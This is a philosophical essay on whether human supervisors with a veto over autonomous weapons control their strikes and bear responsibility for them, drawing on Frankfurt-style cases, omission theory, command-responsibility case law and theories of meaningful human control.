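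Both counterexamples are stronger against capacity as a theory of *action* than as a theory of control. The patient is not raising the arm, but it would be odd to say that the patient has no control over whether it goes up. Similarly, the claim at issue is that the attack was under the officer's control, which does not require that firing the missile was the officer's own action. People often control things they do not do themselves, as a foreman controls work that others carry out. Breathing is the harder case, because the sleeper seems neither to perform the breath nor to control it. The patient differs from the sleeper in having some awareness of what is going on.

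### The driver's eyes

*Agentially Controlled Action* makes that awareness central to a rival account, the "causal control" view. It holds that people control a movement only by actually contributing to it as it unfolds, mostly through many small acts of attention and decision. The paper draws on Wayne Wu, who argues that acting requires attention in order to select one course among many, and on Chandra Sripada, who describes control as a stream of rapid decisions, each lasting a few hundred milliseconds.

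The coasting driver is actively watching the road, predicting where the car will go and repeatedly deciding that it needs no correction. According to the paper, he would no longer be in control if he closed his eyes or started thinking about an argument at work, even with his foot an inch from the brake.

This is persuasive about the driver, but it uses the word "causal" too loosely. When he looks at the road and decides not to brake, his looking causes the decision, but neither changes the car's path. Gravity would have taken the car along the same path if he had been asleep. The paper shows that control requires the driver to be doing something, but not that what he does must affect the car's movement.

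Control by being ready to act does not require a mind. In a room that stays at 20 degrees all day, a working thermostat set to 20 measures the temperature repeatedly and never switches the heating on. A second thermostat has a working switch but a loose sensor that always reads 20, so it also leaves the heating off. The room's temperature is the same in both cases, but only the first thermostat regulates it, because it would have responded to a cold draught.

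Di Nucci defends the capacity view in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* and would resist making attention part of the definition. He calls guidance a passive form of control, since a person can be in control of something without actively controlling it. He also warns that if control is something we do, and an action is whatever we control, then each is explained by the other. This circularity threatens the causal control view if directing one's attention is itself an action, because one would then need to control that as well. The warning does not apply to the officer's case, where nobody is trying to define action. Checking a target against a flight list is an action on any theory, so we can ask what it contributes to control without first settling what makes it an action.

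Di Nucci suggests explaining this capacity either as Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control or as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. The second suggestion helps show how much the two camps share. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, but it will not break when it falls. Similarly, an officer who has stopped looking keeps the general ability to veto a mistaken attack but will not veto one when it comes. Frankfurt asked for a driver who would intervene *if necessary*, and a driver with his eyes closed would not, because he would not know when it was necessary. So a capacity theorist who takes those two words seriously will also want the driver to keep his eyes open.

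### Able to intervene, or willing to?

Mele's other objection to Frankfurt concerns Reckless Al, a driver who watches the road but has decided to keep coasting no matter what. Mele thinks Al is coasting purposively without being prepared to intervene, so being prepared cannot be necessary.

Carter replies that "prepared" has two meanings. In the thick sense, a person is prepared only if they desire or intend to intervene when needed. In the thin sense, being able to intervene is enough. Reckless Al is unprepared in the thick sense but prepared in the thin sense, because the car works and he isn't paralysed. Carter imagines Al heading towards a cliff, determined to go over it. Halfway down, Al sees his family standing across the road and stamps on the brake. Carter argues that if Al could do that, he was able to intervene all along, even when he was determined not to brake.

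The thin sense saves Frankfurt from Mele's objection, but it makes one of Frankfurt's two conditions redundant. He required the driver to be both prepared and in a position to intervene effectively, and in the thin sense being prepared only means being able to intervene. Carter's story also depends on Al looking at the road, which the thin sense leaves out. With his eyes shut, Al would still have had working brakes and loved his family, but he would have run them over.

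For supervisors, the thick sense is the better one. An officer might study every target but have resolved never to veto, perhaps because the system's record is better than any human's. Such an officer could recognise an airliner on the display and still let the system fire. By the thin standard, the officer was ready to intervene, but a captain who had put someone at the console to protect airliners would disagree.

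### The master who never interferes

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has the best-known account of how power can work without being used. Pettit thinks a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes is plainly not free, even if nobody interferes with his choices, because he does everything with the master's permission. On his account, a person is free only if nobody else has a power to interfere that the person does not control. The master who never gives an order still controls the slave, because he watches and would step in if the slave chose something he disliked.

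If the slave happens to want only what the master permits, the master will never intervene, but that doesn't show he has no control. An officer who has never used a veto is like the master in this respect.

Pettit's general notion of control also helps to specify what kind of power a supervisor needs. For him, influence over a process counts as control only if it gives the process some direction or pattern. A police officer directing traffic at a junction controls it, while a man waving his arms in the middle of the junction merely influences it. A naval officer who pressed the veto button at random would likewise only influence the ship's defence. An officer who would press it for every airliner and for no missile holds the defence to a pattern, even during six months in which no airliner appears.

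Other parts of the comparison fail. Slaves know they have a master, so they guess at what he wants, flatter him and avoid what might annoy him. A power he never uses can still change what they do every day. Unless engineers have built the ship's defensive system to adjust to its supervisor, it behaves the same whether or not someone is at the console. An unused veto therefore cannot influence it through intimidation, which is probably the main way unused power affects people.

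Being subject to a master is also a wrong done to the slave, which is why people who share Pettit's view say that even an absent or inattentive master dominates. The slave's standing is the same when nobody is watching, since the master could take an interest again at any time. A missile system has no such standing. People want its supervisor to protect third parties, such as the passengers of an airliner, and an inattentive supervisor does not protect them. So an inattentive master's power over a slave does not show that an inattentive officer still has control over a weapon, because control, unlike domination, depends on someone watching.

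The master also has more time. If he overlooks an act of disobedience on Monday, he can punish it on Friday, and the slave knows it. An officer who fails to notice a mistaken target loses the only chance to save the people on board.

### Two officers with no vetoes

Suppose two officers with working veto buttons have each been on watch for 200 engagements and vetoed none. One, the satisfied officer, checks every marked object against the list of civilian flights, sees nothing wrong and leaves the button alone. The other, the inattentive officer, made the same checks for a week, found no mistakes and now spends the watch reading.

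The inattentive officer largely meets Frankfurt's conditions on some readings. The button is within reach, and the officer knows how to use it. The officer may even be prepared in the thick sense, with a sincere intention to stop the system if it ever picks out an airliner. But that intention has no way to take effect, because the officer has stopped checking whether the system has picked one out.

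The difference between the officers would show if one of the 200 targets were an airliner. The satisfied officer would find it on the flight list and press the button, but the inattentive officer would keep reading and not press it. Even a half-attentive officer may be too late. If the warning comes eight seconds before launch, and checking the object and pressing the button takes five seconds, an officer who needs four seconds to look up from a book will finish one second after the missile has left.

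The two officers also have different reasons for not pressing the button. The satisfied officer didn't press it for target 117 because the object was not on the flight list and nothing else suggested a mistake. The inattentive officer's reason had nothing to do with target 117. Only the satisfied officer resembles Frankfurt's driver, who does nothing *because* the car is going the right way. The driver's satisfaction matters to the story because it connects his inaction to what the car is doing.

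An officer can fall short in other ways, and each leaves the same clean record.

| Officer | Would notice a mistake | Would choose to stop it | Could stop it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, checks every target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inattentive | No | Yes | Only if someone raised the alarm |
| Resolved never to veto | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attentive, with a broken wire | Yes | Yes | No |

If being prepared is understood in the thick sense, only the satisfied officer guides the attacks. In Carter's thin sense, the officer who has resolved never to veto guides them too. The officer with the broken wire is like Al in Mele's demon case, content and unknowingly powerless. Mele concluded that Al's *coasting* is something he does purposively, and by the same reasoning this officer purposively holds back. It doesn't follow that the officer controlled the attack, since pressing the button would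 have changed nothing.

All four rows include a veto button, and it works in three of them, so a working button alone cannot distinguish the satisfied officer from the rest. The row with the broken wire shows that control still requires one. Control also requires a source of information other than the radar, because an officer watching a display that repeats the radar's error would miss the error just as the inattentive officer would.

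Di Nucci's own version of the capacity view handles the inattentive officer less well. *Agentially Controlled Action* reports that he adds a knowledge condition to pick out intentional actions: the person must be someone who "can reasonably be expected to know or find out" what they are doing. Someone who dials an unfamiliar number and happens to reach a friend has not called that friend intentionally. But the inattentive officer, with the flight list lying on the desk, could certainly be expected to find out that target 117 was an airliner, and so meets the condition without knowing what the target was. The condition may be a good test of negligence, but as a test of control it includes the officer, whom the comparison should exclude.

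Real officers will fall between the two extremes, and Frankfurt's "more or less effectively" leaves room for degrees. Suppose an officer checks one target in ten, chosen at random, and three of the 200 targets are mistakes. The officer has about a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. This officer seems to have guided the roughly twenty engagements they checked and to have had little control over the others. A supervisor has this kind of control over particular attacks, so they can have it over one attack and lack it over a later one, even if the equipment hasn't changed.

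The log cannot show when this happens. To find out, someone would have to test what the officer would have done, for instance by putting a simulated airliner on the display during a drill. Even that would show only how the officer behaves in drills. We would need experiments to learn whether people in this position generally stay attentive, because the readiness account does not establish this.

If the system had shot down an airliner at target 117, the inattentive officer, like one who had left the console without permission, would have had no control over the strike but could still be blamed. That blame would have to rest on something other than guidance at the moment of impact, most likely a duty to keep watching.

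## The failed rescue and the military commander: responsibility for not intervening

If the warship's system had shot down an airliner while the officer watched, people would blame the officer for failing to stop it. Frankfurt's Jones, by contrast, acted, and Frankfurt holds him responsible for the act although he could not have avoided it. Philosophers who accept that verdict still disagree about whether people can be responsible for *failing* to do what they could not have done.

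### John and the sharks

The standard example comes from Fischer and Ravizza. John is walking by the sea when he notices a child struggling in the water some way out. He thinks a rescue would be easy, but he doesn't want to make the effort and walks on. The child drowns. Unknown to John, there were sharks in the water between them that would have eaten him before he reached the child.

John could not have saved the child, and Fischer judges that he is not responsible for failing to do so. Almost everyone in the debate agrees. John is still responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, and he is no better a person than if there had been no sharks in the water.

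In a companion case, Matthew sees a drowning child and dives in at once. If he had thought about staying on the beach, irresistible guilt would have driven him into the water anyway. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems to deserve praise for the rescue.

Like Black in Frankfurt's example, the sharks never intervene. John didn't know about them, and removing them would change nothing about what happened or why. By the reasoning of Frankfurt's 1969 paper, they should therefore not affect his responsibility, but they seem to limit what he is responsible for. The argument from the unused power uses the same reasoning to dismiss the officer's veto, but that reasoning looks much weaker when the charge is failing to act.

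Fischer at first concluded that people can be responsible for an act they could not have avoided, but for an omission only if they could have done what they omitted. He defended this view in *Responsibility and Failure* and later with Ravizza. If it is right, the power to intervene matters to the officer's responsibility, even though Jones can be responsible without having had alternatives.

### Frankfurt's reply and Fischer's repair

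Frankfurt replied in 1994, in a short paper that Fischer quotes. He agreed that John is not responsible when there are sharks, but denied that John's inability to save the child explains why. In Frankfurt's variant there are no sharks, but if John had even begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have stopped him from considering it. John still could not have saved the child. The desire never arises, and John walks on out of laziness, as before. Frankfurt thought that John is responsible in this case for the child's not being saved, just as Matthew is responsible for the rescue.

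Alison McIntyre makes the same contrast with a forest ranger who decides not to light a backfire that would stop an approaching fire. In one version, the ranger's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet. In the other, the equipment works, but a neurologist hired by opponents of fire prevention would have stopped the ranger from deciding to use it. The ranger could not have stopped the fire in either version, but seems responsible only in the second, because there an attempt would have worked.

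By 1997 Fischer had given up the asymmetry and used guidance control to explain these verdicts. He adapted his two tests for the consequences of acts to cover failures to produce some result in the world.

1. The person's failure to move in a certain way comes from their own moderately reasons-responsive process.
2. If the person had moved in that way, the result would have been different, setting aside any outside event that did not happen but would have brought about the same result.

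John passes the first test in both stories, since he would have gone into the water for a good enough reason. The irresistible desire does not count against him because it played no part in his actual thinking. He fails the second test in the story with the sharks, because the child would have drowned even if he had swum out. Fischer can therefore excuse John in that story without making responsibility depend on the ability to do otherwise.

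On the warship, the bodily omission is not pressing the button, and the second test is whether pressing it would have stopped the missile. If the button's wire is broken, pressing it would have done nothing, as with the ranger's wet matches. So even on the account that gives least importance to alternatives, what an officer is responsible for depends partly on whether the veto works.

Fischer's account is harder to accept when the obstacle lies in the person's own character. McIntyre imagines a guest who politely declines fried crickets. To accept them, the guest would have had to look more closely, and revulsion would then have made eating them impossible. McIntyre thinks it implausible to hold the guest responsible for not eating them. Fischer disagrees, because the revulsion never arose. Suppose an officer never looks at the targets but would freeze in panic on recognising an airliner.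 By Fischer's reasoning, the panic doesn't affect the officer's responsibility because it never occurred, but a navy would have strong reason to consider it when deciding whether that officer should supervise the weapon.

### What if John had tried?

In *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, Clarke (2011) argues that Fischer and Ravizza's account goes wrong even in simple cases. A man's head itches and he decides not to scratch it. Unknown to him, steel bars around his arm would have blocked his hand. Clarke thinks the man is plainly not responsible for not scratching, but the account implies that he is. Scratching is a mere bodily movement, so only the account's first test applies, and the bars don't affect its result because they are not part of the process behind his decision.

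Clarke proposes a different necessary condition. People are responsible for omitting to do something only if they could have done it had they intended to, or if they are responsible for the fact that they could not have. The second alternative covers Carolina Sartorio's case of a man who releases sharks into the water and, because of them, cannot save a drowning child the next day.

Several variants of the beach story separate the two accounts.

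| What would have happened if John had set out to help | Fischer and Ravizza's account | Clarke |
|---|---|---|
| Sharks already in the water would have eaten him | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Someone monitoring his thoughts would have kept him from deciding to help, though nothing would have blocked an attempt | Responsible | Responsible |
| A man would have released sharks from a pen, and they would have eaten him | Responsible | Not responsible |
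| A biologist would have lured the free sharks away in time | Not responsible, as Clarke applies it | Responsible |

The last two rows depend on the events that Fischer and Ravizza set aside. Fischer and Ravizza ignore the opening of the pen because nobody opened it, and Clarke argues that they must then ignore the biologist too. Similar cases can arise with weapons. A captain might stand ready to countermand any veto, or an engineer watching a dead veto button might be ready to cut power to the launcher as soon as the officer pressed it. An officer who wants to save an airliner has an effective veto only in the engineer's case. Clarke's condition gives the right result in both cases, so it is the better guide to what a supervisor could have done.

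Sartorio also rejects the simple asymmetry, but she replaces it with another. She thinks that people are responsible for a result through an act or omission only if that act or omission caused it. On her view, acts and omissions differ in what they can cause. A man who shoots someone causes the death even if a second gunman would have fired a moment later. But John does not cause the drowning by staying on the beach, because he would not have prevented it by going in. An act can create or strengthen a threat, while an omission can at most let an existing threat continue.

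She also doubts Frankfurt's verdict on the version without sharks. John is responsible for deciding not to help, but the child dies because he *doesn't decide to help*, which would also have been true if he had dithered until it was too late. Given the irresistible desire, he could not have decided to help, so calling him responsible for that omission assumes what Frankfurt needed to show. Clarke partly concedes the point. He thinks John can clearly be responsible for not saving the child, but finds it unclear whether John is responsible for not deciding to save the child.

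Swenson makes a more radical challenge in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, arguing that John is not responsible when the sharks are loose, and that it should make no difference if they are in a pen that someone would open, or if the obstacle is someone who would interfere with John's thoughts. But then John is not responsible in Frankfurt's version either, and it becomes hard to say why Jones is. Cova (2017) replies that Swenson overlooks two basic conditions for responsibility, one about whether the person performed the act and the other about what explains it. Cova also cites studies in which most people held the agent in a Frankfurt-style case responsible.

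The dispute is still open. *Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions* (2021) argues against the asymmetry without assuming anything about what omissions are. Fischer returned to a version of the asymmetry in 2017, and now holds that responsibility for failing to bring about a result, such as a rescue, requires the ability to bring it about. If he is right, an officer is responsible for failing to stop an attack only if the officer could have stopped it, whatever we say about Jones.

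### A veto in time and a veto too late

Suppose two ships each mark an airliner as target 117 eight seconds before launch. The officer on each ship notices the mark after two seconds and takes four more to find the aircraft on the list of civilian flights. Each then decides, as callously as John, not to bother pressing the button, which would have taken one second.

On one ship, the veto signal reaches the launcher almost at once, so pressing the button would have cancelled the launch with about a second to spare. On the other, a software update has added a three-second delay, and nobody told the officer. The signal would have arrived ten seconds after the mark appeared and two seconds after launch, and the missile cannot be aborted in flight.

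The officers made the same decision for the same reasons. Every account above implies that the officer with the fast signal is responsible for failing to stop the attack. The officer with the slow signal is in John's position, responsible for deciding not to try but not for failing to save the passengers. Fischer's second test, Clarke's condition and Sartorio's view about causes all imply that this officer is not responsible for that failure.

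This excuse holds only for a veto sent after the check. If the officer had pressed the button on first seeing the mark, the signal would have reached the launcher after six seconds, in time to stop the missile. Sartorio draws a similar distinction in the case of an absent-minded lifeguard, who could not have saved a swimmer just by jumping in because he would have forgotten the life preserver. She distinguishes his failure to jump in from his failure to jump in *with the life preserver*, which did contribute to the death. Nothing about the target would have justified pressing the button before checking, unless standing orders told the officer to veto first and check afterwards.

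Clarke's exception matters if the officer installed the delay, or knew of it and kept quiet. Like the man who released the sharks, that officer may be responsible for not stopping the attack, even though no veto sent after the check could have stopped it. If a contractor carelessly introduced the delay, the contractor may be the one responsible.

The officer who spends the watch reading never decides anything about target 117, so Clarke's treatment of forgetting fits better. A man who plans to buy milk on his way home may be responsible for not buying it even if he forgot, but not if the shop had run out. Clarke leaves open whether his responsibility must derive from something he did earlier or whether he can be directly responsible for the omission. On the first view, the officer is responsible for the attack because they decided to open the book. On either view, a working veto supports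 holding the officer responsible, because they could have used it if they had intended to.

### Effective control in Čelebići and the Rome Statute

Criminal law usually punishes people for failing to prevent harm only if they had a duty to act, as parents have a duty to feed their child. Military commanders have such a duty towards the people their troops might harm. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty in connection with subordinates' crimes without having ordered them or taken part.

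The leading case concerns Čelebići, a prison camp in central Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces held Serb detainees in 1992. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) gave its trial judgment in 1998 and its appeal judgment in 2001. The judges required three things:

- a relationship of superior and subordinate between the accused and those who committed the crimes;
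- that the superior knew, or had reason to know, that a subordinate was about to commit a crime or had done so;
- that the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the person who committed it.

The relationship depends on effective control, which the judges defined as the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Formal rank alone does not decide whether someone has it. The tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, because of the authority he had in practice. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a prominent figure in the local war effort, because the prosecution had not proved that he commanded the camp and its guards. The appeal judges held that substantial influence over subordinates is not enough without effective control.

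This test depends on what a superior can do, whether or not the superior ever does it. Mucić's failure to stop the abuse was part of the case against him, so he could hardly have used it to prove that he lacked control. A power that exists only on paper is not enough. The trial judges held that international law cannot oblige a superior to do the impossible, and that only measures within the superior's power count. By analogy, the officer with the slow signal would have a defence to the charge of failing to prevent the attack.

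The judges did not, however, require proof that the superior's failure caused the crime, reasoning that a failure to punish comes after the crime and so cannot have caused it. Under Sartorio's principle, such a failure could not make the superior responsible for the crime itself. One way to reconcile the ruling with the principle is to say that the commander is responsible for neglecting a duty and the subordinate for the killing, but lawyers dispute whether this describes the doctrine correctly.

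Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a similar rule for crimes by forces under a commander's "effective command and control". It also requires that the crimes resulted from the commander's "failure to exercise control properly". This wording implies that a commander can have control without exercising it.

The two courts' standards of knowledge differ, and the difference matters for inattentive supervisors. Article 28 covers a military commander who *should have known* of the crimes in the circumstances. The ICTY appeal judges asked whether information that would have put the superior on notice was available. The superior need not have read that information, but was not liable merely for neglecting to look for it. An unread flight list on the officer's desk would probably satisfy either standard, if these standards applied to weapons.

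### Bemba, the remote commander

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement that sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 to support its president against a rebellion. The troops murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 an ICC trial chamber found that Bemba had had effective control over them and had failed to take the measures open to him. It convicted him and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

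In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that many of the individual crimes in the conviction fell outside the charges. For the rest, it found serious errors in the trial judges' conclusion that he had not done enough. The trial judges had not properly considered the difficulties he faced, as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country, in investigating and prosecuting the troops' crimes. They also had not properly addressed his claim that he had written to the Central African authorities about an investigation. The majority said that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not use hindsight to list what else the commander might have done. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

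The majority's conclusion about the measures Bemba took was enough to acquit him, so it did not decide that he lacked effective control, and the case does not show that distance removes control. Under its reasoning, a commander can have control, fail to prevent crimes and still not be guilty, because the law requires only measures that are reasonable in the circumstances. Bemba had months to order inquiries and write letters, whereas a supervisor with an eight-second warning can do little except press a button or leave it alone. A fair assessment of the supervisor's conduct would have to begin with what they could see and do in that time.

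### Why the doctrine does not fit machines

Command responsibility depends on someone else's crime. Mucić could be held responsible for failing to stop or punish the guards at Čelebići only because they had committed murder and torture. A weapon that mistakes an airliner for a missile commits no crime. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that machines lack the intentions and other mental states that criminal guilt requires. Without a crime by a subordinate, Article 28 does not apply, however easily the supervisor could have prevented the deaths.

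The duty to punish has no sensible counterpart either, because nobody can punish a missile system. A commander can court-martial a soldier, and the prospect of this may restrain others. The nearest equivalent for a missile system would be to switch it off after a mistaken attack, report the fault and keep it out of use until someone has repaired it. These steps protect people from the next attack, but they don't hold a wrongdoer to account.

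Command responsibility can still apply between the captain and the officer. Suppose the officer recognises the airliner and deliberately lets the system fire to kill the passengers. If that is a crime, a captain who knew of the plan and could have relieved the officer may be liable under the doctrine, because the officer is a human subordinate. The officer may also be directly liable, and the law of war imposes a separate duty to cancel or suspend certain attacks. But if the officer makes an honest mistake, the officer may have committed no crime for which the captain could bear command responsibility.

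Lawmakers could borrow the test of material ability for a new rule about weapons, but they would have to decide what replaces the subordinate's crime. If every wrongful strike counted, supervisors could face prosecution for strikes caused by hidden sensor faults. Lawmakers could instead limit the rule to strikes that a supervisor should have recognised as wrongful, but it would then punish careless supervision and would hardly need the analogy with troops.

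### Miller on shared responsibility

Miller holds the people around the weapon responsible, rather than the weapon or one supervisor alone. On his account, each person is individually responsible for their own contribution and jointly responsible with the others for the outcome. Suppose one soldier studies drone footage and confirms that a man is planting a bomb, and another fires. Each acts expecting the other to do their part, and both want the man killed only if he is planting a bomb. They are jointly responsible for his death.

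When a weapon does both jobs, Miller assigns the responsibility to those who decided to deploy it and, in some cases, to those who could have overridden it. He calls the power to override a form of "meta control". The operator can shut the weapon down or take over from it, although it will usually fight much less well when a person operates it. A supervisor with only a veto has less meta control.

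Miller distinguishes three situations for weapons with a human on the loop.

- **There is time to judge each attack.** The people involved have enough time and information to decide reliably whether to override.
- **There are too many attackers to judge each one.** The operator can still stop the whole process, especially at the moment it begins. Miller's example is a ship defending itself against a squadron of crewed aircraft where no civilians are present.
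- **There is one attacker, and too little time.** Someone could physically press the override but could not make an informed judgement first, even though civilians nearby make such a judgement morally necessary. Miller suggests a suicide attacker bringing a massively destructive bomb to a city.

In the ship's case, Miller holds the operator responsible both for failing to override the process *as required*, for instance by standard operating procedures, and for overriding it when the procedures forbid this. The operator's responsibility therefore depends on both the power to stop the weapon and a role that specifies when to use it. A cook passing the console could reach the same button but has not been assigned to watch for airliners.

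In the case of the suicide attacker, Miller calls the decision to deploy such a weapon a moral dilemma. He thinks deployment may sometimes be justified, and that the commanders who decide on it are jointly responsible for the results. This seems right about the commanders, but it gives the override little role. Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, yet he may permit this one, which nobody can override on the basis of an informed judgement. The override could still stop an obvious malfunction, but when the mistake is the ordinary one of attacking the wrong target, this weapon barely differs from those he would ban.

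He thinks that armed forces can close remaining gaps in responsibility by designing better roles, with duties that people accept in advance. For example, a navy could make the captain and the officer jointly answerable for every strike in automatic mode. This would settle who is accountable afterwards, but it would not give the officer more time to stop a missile.

### Does responsibility for the failure imply control of the attack?

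If an officer's responsibility for not stopping an attack comes from earlier conduct, it does not show that the officer controlled the attack. This answers the argument that the officer must have had control because responsibility requires it. An officer who cut the veto wire on Monday may be responsible for failing to stop Tuesday's strike, but had no power over that strike when it happened. The officer who was reading is also answerable, for deciding to stop watching. Neither guided the attack, and a court would not need to find that they had in order to blame them.

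The commander who fails to punish is a different case, because effective control in the ICTY's sense is control over *people*, and it continues from one day to the next. A commander can have it even if he learns of a particular murder only the next morning. Similarly, a captain might control a weapon system throughout a deployment, by choosing its settings and deciding whether to switch it on or off, without controlling the strike on target 117.

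The inference is strongest for the officer with the fast signal, who recognised the airliner and let the missile go. The launch depended on that officer's choice at the time. Clarke would resist calling the omission an exercise of control, since he suspects that most omissions are simply absences of action. But a person can have control without exercising it, as the wording of Article 28 assumes. This officer controlled whether the strike went ahead, though not which target the system selected or when it fired.

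The working signal and the recognised airliner show that the officer controlled the strike, and we had to know about both before we could say what the officer was responsible for. To establish control, an investigator must therefore time the veto signal and find out what the officer had seen. Finding the officer to blame is not enough, because an officer who was reading a book might also be to blame without having controlled the strike.

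## A strike with children near the target: what rival theories of control say

An armed drone circles a town, looking for a rocket launcher that has been firing into the next valley. The drone selects and attacks targets by itself, but a supervisor at a distant base watches its video and can veto each attack. The drone finds the launcher and marks it on the supervisor's screen. Twenty seconds later it releases a missile, which nobody can abort during its five-second flight. The blast will kill anyone within 30 metres. Some children are playing football 80 metres from the launcher, and a child running at four metres a second could reach the blast area in twelve and a half seconds. None of them runs that way. The supervisor does not use the veto, the missile destroys the launcher, and the children are unhurt.

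Whether anyone controlled this strike seems to depend on what would have happened if a child had run in. The drone's software might have detected the child and held fire, or ignored the child. The supervisor might have been watching the street, ready to veto, or reading messages. These possibilities give four versions of the strike, with the same outcome for the launcher and the children in each.

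### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the question of whether children are present at a target to explain their theory of meaningful human control. They start from guidance control, in which an action comes from a process that is the agent's own and responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a process inside one person's head, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to the machines through which people act and to the people who operate those machines. They then set two conditions that an arrangement of people and machines must meet.

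The first is tracking, an idea they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Suppose a television viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, which had the same two players. The viewer comes back, sees one of them win match point and switches off, believing that he has won this year's title. The same player does win when this year's match resumes, but the viewer did not know that he would, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

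By the same test, a drone tracks the presence of children if it would register them when they are there and not when they are absent. The arrangement must also track the relevant human reasons. If the figures near the launcher turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the people behind the weapon might have reason to attack, and the weapon's behavior should change accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfect reliability, and they let the acceptable threshold depend on the purpose.

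A good record does not establish tracking. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by detecting the snow in the wolf pictures. A drone could have the same fault if it had learned to recognise children by their school bags. It would hold fire correctly on school days, then kill a child without a bag on a Saturday. It would also fail if it responded too late. A child can run 20 metres while the missile is in flight, so the drone must hold fire for any child within 50 metres of the launcher, even though the blast reaches only 30.

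The second condition is tracing, named for cases like drunk driving, where the driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink. At least one person who designs or uses the weapon must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that other people may rightly blame them for its effects. Suppose the drone's programmers know that it cannot detect a child whom an adult is carrying, but they assume that commanders will keep it away from homes. The commander accepts responsibility for every strike but believes that the drone detects all children. The arrangement fails the tracing condition because, although everyone means well, no one meets both requirements.

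Meeting this condition is hard work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including how well it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once. Van den Hoven also argues that users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should before relying on automatic collision avoidance. So the drone's supervisor would have to test the picture and the veto before the watch begins.

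Neither condition requires anyone's reasons to be good. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the attack as under meaningful human control, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons. A drone that ignores children may therefore be under meaningful control when a ruthless commander sends it but not when a decent commander sends it by mistake. This is odd but defensible, since control and decency are different things. But applying the tracking condition requires first deciding whose reasons are relevant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this.

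Wood thinks that tracking requires too much of machines. He gives the example of a smart thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels. Because the owner is wearing a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the office, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers from the cold. The thermostat did not respond to the colleague's needs, but Wood insists that the owner controlled it throughout and merely forgot about the colleague. He adds that if his man who fires blindly into the air lacked control because he didn't know where the bullets would land, a gust of wind would remove control too. International law also does not require a weapon to respond to reasons.

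Wood is right that the owner controlled the thermostat, but it is less clear that the owner controlled what happened to the colleague. Similarly, a commander may be able to make the drone do whatever its settings prescribe, but nothing in the arrangement would spare a child who ran in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call the commander's control merely causal. They compare such a system to a person on strong drugs, whose mind still moves their body but no longer responds properly to reasons.

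### Two kinds of "what if"

The tracking condition concerns what the drone would have done if a child had run into the blast area, although none did. Following Fischer and Ravizza, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use such imagined events only to show that the actual process has "some actually operative dispositional feature". They do not imply that the agent could have brought those events about. Whether an airbag works, for example, depends on what it would do in a crash, but this is a fact about the airbag as it is now, even if the driver has no way of causing a crash. Similarly, whether the drone would have held fire is a fact about the software running that afternoon and does not depend on anyone being able to send a child into the blast area.

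We can also ask what would have happened if the supervisor had pressed the veto button. Here we imagine a change in what the supervisor does, rather than in the street, and the answer shows what power the supervisor had.

Both sides rely on hypothetical facts. A process is reasons-responsive only because of what it would have done in other circumstances, so those who locate control in actual guidance cannot dismiss the supervisor's veto just because its use is hypothetical. They need to explain why hypothetical facts about the process matter to control when hypothetical facts about the supervisor's power do not.

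### Robust tracking control

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich bases his account of control on a person's power. He also borrows from Nozick, but he models his account on regulative control, the more demanding of Fischer and Ravizza's two kinds. On his definition, a person has robust tracking control over an outcome if there is an order the person can give such that:

1. if they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
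2. if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

Himmelreich uses "order" loosely enough to include instructions to a machine, so a veto can count as an order. He does not say which situations are relevantly similar.

Himmelreich wants to show that a commander has enough control to prevent a responsibility gap. A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time meets both conditions, because the weapon would bomb the compound if ordered to and would not otherwise. But commanders may also send a weapon to patrol a large region and attack any legitimate targets it finds. Such a commander does not control whether the weapon bombs this launcher, since in similar situations it might have found a different target or none. According to Himmelreich, the commander still controls a broader "probabilistic outcome",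 which is that the weapon goes out and either bombs something or does not.

Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but does control whether one of them dies, and is plainly responsible. Himmelreich thinks a commander must likewise answer for the risk of sending out a weapon, even if it then bombs soldiers trying to surrender. He accepts that the commander is not, strictly speaking, responsible for that particular bombing.

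This is a reasonable account of responsibility for taking risks, but the commander controls much less than the killer does. The killer's machine guarantees a death, while the commander's outcome includes everything that a deployed weapon might do or fail to do, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether the weapon is deployed. This leaves open whether anyone controlled the strike on the launcher. Himmelreich also offers his definition only as a sufficient condition for control, but he uses it to conclude that the commander lacks control over a particular bombing, which would require a necessary condition.

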